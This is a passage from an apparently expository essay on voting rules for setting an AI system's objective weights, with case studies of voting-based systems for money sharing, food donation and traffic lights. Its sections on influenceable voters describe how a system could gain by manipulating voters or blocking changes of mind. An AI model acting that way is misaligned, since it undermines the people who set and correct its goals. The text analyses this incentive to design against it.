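Their bound on the loss of average utility also requires the median to approach the mean as the number of annotators grows, which need not happen in a skewed population. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly dislike a feature, with a value of −0.1, and 40% love it, with a value of 1. The mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the system removes the feature however many annotators there are. The median does not depend on how extreme the values on either side of it are, which limits the effect of lying but also means that a minority's strong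 feelings count no more than weak ones.

### How the rules compare

The table applies four tests to each rule. For copied voters, it assumes that every copy has a full vote or a full budget.

| Rule | Free of cycles? | Protects a minority? | Truthful? | Effect of copied voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No, with three or more options | No | Only with two options | A majority of copies controls the result |
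| Median of one weight | Yes | Only with suitable fixed ballots | Yes, if preferences are single-peaked | A majority of copies controls the result |
| Independent markets | Yes | Gives voters who back one party a proportional share, unless others form a pact | Yes for individuals, if they judge by distance | Weight grows with the number of copies |
| Minimum weights, then a majority vote | No | Guarantees weight but not utility | Only with two options | Copies can control the remaining weight |
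| Supermajority | Only if the threshold is high enough | Yes, if the minority can block changes | Only with two options | Copies can block changes, then force them |
| Random voter | Yes | Gives it a proportional chance | Yes | Chance grows with the number of copies |
| Quadratic voting | Yes, if votes match stakes | Only if it has more at stake in total | No | Copies gain even if they share a budget |
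| Borda | Yes | No guarantee | No | Influence grows with the number of copies |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | No | No | A majority of copies controls the result |
| Proportional veto core | Yes | Gives it a proportional veto | No guarantee | Veto grows with the number of copies |
| Quantile fairness | Yes | Guarantees every party a rank of at least 37% | No | None |

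## Trials with real voters, and voting again later

All of these voting rules take the voters' preferences as given. A few experiments have used people's votes or stated priorities in a working system, where preferences are harder to determine.

### A game in which players voted on the referee

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind to share out money in a way that most people would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players receive unequal funds and either keep the money or invest it in a common pool. The pool always grows, but a referee decides who gets the proceeds. The players spend ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then vote for the one they want in a final game. They keep what they earn in that game, so a dishonest vote could cost them money.

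One referee followed a rule fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning produced the other, as follows:

1. The researchers recorded many groups of people playing, and trained a neural network to imitate them.
2. The imitation players provided as many games as the training needed, and the system adjusted its sharing rule to win more of their votes.
3. New human players then compared the result with the fixed rules. One of these was a libertarian rule that pays people in proportion to what they put in.

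The new players voted for the trained referee more often than for the fixed rules. It was also more popular than human referees whom the researchers had trained to win votes.

The system had learned to look at how much of their own money people invested, and it gave extra to the most generous. Suppose one player has 10 coins and three have 4, and the pool doubles. Everyone invests half except one of the poorer players, who invests nothing, so there are 18 coins to share. (The table leaves out the extra reward for generosity.)

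| Sharing rule | Richer player | Each poorer investor | Non-investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| In proportion to the share of own funds invested | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last rule beats the libertarian one by two votes to one if the non-investor abstains. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained on votes serves the majority at the minority's expense. They made the richer players the minority in their game, and they say that designers still need to work out how to balance the two groups.

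The minority in the game, the richer player, has some protection that a party to an AI system may lack. If all four players invest half, there are 22 coins to share, or 5.5 each under the last rule. A referee who paid only the three poorer players could give them 7.33 each, but the richer player would soon stop investing, and the other three would then get 4 each. M has no such leverage in the three-party example, because P gives A and B the same utilities whether or not M objects.

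Beating several fixed rules also doesn't mean beating every possible rule, since any division of a fixed sum can be outvoted.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra, 2022) describes the project as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. That seems fair, since the players had no say in the game or in making votes the goal. Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, told the University of Exeter (2022) that the method keeps humans "in the loop". Humans were in the loop for the final test, but the votes that shaped the policy came from imitations of people. The players voted on policies, not weights, and had experienced both policies before they voted. Few people voting on weights could do the same. The machine acted only as the referee, and its own interests didn't count.

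### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and other donors would otherwise throw away. Its dispatchers chose a recipient organisation for each load by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and representatives of recipient organisations on a system to recommend recipients.

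Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and several other factors. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When they compared their rules with the estimated weights, ten preferred the weights and five preferred their own rules.

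Writing a rule and choosing between pairs could give quite different weights for the same person. One staff member's written rule favoured poorer neighbourhoods, but her choices favoured short journeys, because comparing pairs made her think about daily operations. She kept the weights from her choices. A volunteer who had been inconsistent about the size of organisations decided, while writing a rule, that size shouldn't matter. Asking voters for weights directly may therefore produce a different objective from asking them about cases, even if the same people vote honestly both times.

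For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A human dispatcher makes the final choice. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how much say each group should have. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members has about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the six donors has fewer than two. Because each group's total is fixed, recruiting another donor would not give donors more votes, which already limits one kind of copying.

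Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the least say or tied them for last, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes people can agree on unequal power. But the participants shared a charitable aim and had little to lose, unlike the selfish voters who divided the weights earlier.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations:

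| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Equality alone is easy to achieve, since choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32. The system also sent food to poorer areas without lengthening the journeys, which is more impressive. However, the test was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face. Nobody delivered any food, so we can't tell whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

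The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients know little about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so the staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. The clients were therefore parties without a vote. The models cast votes on behalf of people but had no interests that counted. They voted on outcomes, one donation at a time, using weights that people had given or implied.

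*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues more broadly, using the case of assigning students to schools, that collecting individual preferences can get in the way of social justice and that people need more expressive ways to take part. In the food project, the researchers selected the factors from earlier interviews, so participants could weigh them but could not change what the charity did. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and income.

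### Traffic lights that take a vote every five seconds

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) turns votes directly into weights, although the voters are simulated drivers. The system controls the traffic lights where two one-way roads cross. A controller trained only to reduce the number of stops learned never to change the lights, which left cars on one road waiting forever, while one trained only to reduce waiting changed them constantly, so cars kept having to stop.

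Half the drivers want fewer stops for everybody, and the other half want shorter waits for everybody. Every five seconds, the system polls the drivers approaching the junction. Under majority rule, the more popular objective gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under the proportional rule, each objective's weight is its share of the votes.

The system then uses the weights to combine the two controllers' ratings of the possible actions. Suppose six of ten drivers vote for fewer stops, and the ratings are:

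| | Keep the lights | Change the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer stops | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Shorter waits | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Majority rule | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Proportional rule | 0.37 | **0.63** |

Under the proportional rule, the minority's choice wins because changing the lights affects waiting a great deal and stops very little. In simulations by Korecki and colleagues, both rules avoided the extremes of the single-purpose controllers. The proportional rule did better than majority rule at four of six traffic levels and equally well at one. At the remaining level, it had fewer stops but longer waits. In light traffic, a controller trained on a formula fixed in advance, the product of the two measures, did better than voting.

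The ratings also depend on the units of the rewards. The system converts each controller's expected returns into ratings that add up to 1, using a function of the difference between the returns. If the engineers multiplied the rewards for fewer stops by ten, the ratings of 0.55 and 0.45 would become about 0.88 and 0.12. The proportional rule would then keep the lights as they are, even though no driver had changed their vote.

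These weights apply to criteria rather than parties, so a driver on a blocked road has no weight of their own. In a later study of street networks, *Democratizing traffic control in smart cities* (Korecki, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), simulated agents voted on policies by choosing which trained controller should run a junction. The paper reports good performance on several goals at once rather than the best possible performance on one.

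### Estimating a society's weights without a vote

Newer trials in which people vote on a learning system's objective are hard to find. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*) infer the weights from people's comparisons instead of a vote. People compare two recorded runs of a system, both overall and on particular values such as safety or comfort. The method estimates one shared reward function for each value and sorts people into clusters with different weights. It then trains a policy that can follow any cluster's weights.

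Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated societies. In a firefighting task with 15 agents and five sets of weights, the method usually found four clusters and reproduced about 97% of the agents' overall comparisons. An earlier version, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, reproduced about 92%, but its policies performed very poorly. Their largest shortfall from the best achievable return averaged 46.7, against 0.17 for the new method. The new method also collects comparisons of runs that the system produces during training, so it can correct rewards that fit the original comparisons but lead to bad behaviour. A designer who checks only whether a model agrees with people's stated preferences could easily miss this problem.

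Giving each cluster its own policy works for personal assistants, but not for a traffic light or the three-party system, which can follow only one policy at a time. For those, someone still has to combine the clusters' weights. No machine's interests counted in this study or in the traffic studies.

### When people change their minds

Korecki and colleagues give a good reason for voting more than once. Suppose all the drivers start out wanting fewer stops, and the system blocks one road. Drivers on that road would probably begin to care more about waiting, and a new vote would release them. Weights that nobody can revise would leave them there. (In the simulation itself, each driver's preference is fixed, and the vote changes only because different cars arrive.)

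Preferences also change when people think about them, as they did in the food project, where 13 participants chose to retrain their models after writing a rule. For this reason, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, attach a date to each person's considered preferences, but they leave open how to combine them. A vote on weights should also have a date, after which the weights expire or the voters confirm them. Under Critch's rule, by contrast, the weights shift with the accuracy of the parties' forecasts, without a new vote.

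If the voters are in a majority cycle, as with x, y and z, each new vote can overturn the last one, and the system may never follow one policy long enough to carry it out well.

### A system that can influence its voters

A more serious problem arises if the system can affect the next vote. Suppose it runs for two periods, with a vote on the weights in between, and the designer scores the later period by the later weights. In the three-party example, the highest achievable weighted sum is 5.67 with equal weights, 10 if A gets all the weight, 6 if B does, and 4 if M does. Persuading the voters to give A all the weight instead of equal weights would therefore raise the later score by 4.33. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain would offset a loss of up to 3.9 in the first period.

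The result holds for other numbers too. For any one policy, the weighted sum is a linear function of the weights. The best achievable score is the maximum of these functions, so it is always highest at a point where one party has all the weight. The implied weights of maximin make the best achievable score as low as possible. A system that gains from influencing the vote therefore has an incentive to steer people away from the weights that protect the worst-off party and towards whichever party is easiest to satisfy.

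*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models cases where what a person wants can change, including through the system's actions. It extends the Markov decision process with a set of possible reward functions, so the same event can be worth more or less depending on what the person wants at the time. Using this model, the paper finds that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence. It also compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for, and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

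A system that is too cautious about switching policies can get stuck with one. Suppose it follows Q and may switch only to a policy that is better by both today's weights and tomorrow's. Today's weights are equal, and tomorrow's will be 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for M. P is better than Q only by today's weights, and R only by tomorrow's, so the system can never leave Q.

A ban on all influence would also prevent some welcome changes of mind. One of the charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. The system gave her accurate information by showing her the volunteers' models, and she began to question how much weight she gave to travel time.

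### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard proposes removing the incentive by having models of people as they are today rate possible futures. Each model explores a simulation of a future before rating it, and the design combines the ratings. Hibbard had earlier suggested rewarding an AI system when people looked and sounded happy, but he later saw that such a system might alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

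The calculation leaves out the ratings that people would give after the system had changed them. In the two-period example, the system would score the later period with today's equal weights. Persuading voters to favour A would leave the best score at 5.67, so persuasion would not be worthwhile if it had even a small downside. Like Moret, Hibbard counts only people who already exist, so the system gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

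The drawback is that the system ignores what people learn later. Suppose the voters come to realise, without any manipulation, that M's interests deserve a weight of 0.8. R is best under the new weights, but under the old ones it scores 4 and P scores 5.67, so the system would carry on with P. If it expected a new vote to impose R, it would even have an incentive to stop people from changing their minds.

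Hibbard accepts the first part of this objection. He compares a system that serves outdated values to a present-day world governed by the prejudices of past centuries, and he would have the system relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. This update is part of the system's definition, so it takes place whether or not it serves the current objective. But a system that can predict the update might try to influence it. The designer could make the system plan as if the current weights would last forever. It would then have no reason to win over voters or obstruct them, although it might start long projects that the next vote would cancel.

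The system may change people as a side effect of what it does, and those people will then vote on the next weights. Designers could watch for this by also polling people who have had no contact with the system. A growing gap between their answers and those of users would be a sign that the system may be changing its users, though it wouldn't show which group was right.

Hibbard would also let the membership change. Existing members could admit new beings by consensus, including beings created in new ways. A machine could eventually become a party this way.

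### Checks before relying on a voted objective

A designer can test how much a result depends on choices that the voters never made. Take the earlier five voters, who want M's weight to be 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8. At the median of 0.45, A and B get 0.275 each, and the system selects P. The designer then repeats the calculation with one thing changed at a time:

| Check | Change | Policy selected |
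|---|---|---|
| Rescale a party | Raise M's utilities by 25% | Q |
| | Multiply M's utilities by 2.5 | R |
| Copy a voter | Add two copies of the voter who wants 0.8 | Q |
| | Add four copies of that voter | R |
| Remove a party | Remove A | Q |
| | Remove B or M | P |
| Move a weight slightly | Move 0.05 from A to M | Q |
| | Move 0.05 from A to B | P or Q |
| | Move 0.05 from B to M | P |

The designer should report every change of policy and what each party would gain or lose by it. Here, if the policy switches from P to Q, A loses four units and M gains two. Moving 0.05 of the weight, or a 25% error in M's scale, is enough to cause this switch, so the vote has not really settled the choice between P and Q. The voters could choose between those policies directly, since majority rule has its strongest justification when the choice is between two options.

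Removing a party should change the result if that party's interests matter. Adding voters should also change it if they are new people with views of their own, but it is a problem if someone can easily create voters.

These checks need little extra training with a weighted sum. Rescaling a party's rewards has the same effect on the ranking as changing its weight, removing a party sets its weight to zero, and copying a voter matters only if it changes the weights. The designer can therefore run all four checks on one policy that takes the weights as an input, like the one Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train. Maximin has no voted weights to change, so the designer would vary the scaling factors instead and expect effects in the opposite direction.

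An objective can also pass the checks only because it already gives one party little or no weight. If the voters give A and B half the weight each and M none, the system selects P. It still selects P if the designer rescales M's utilities, removes M, or moves 0.05 of the weight to M. The designer should therefore look for weights at or near zero before running the other checks.
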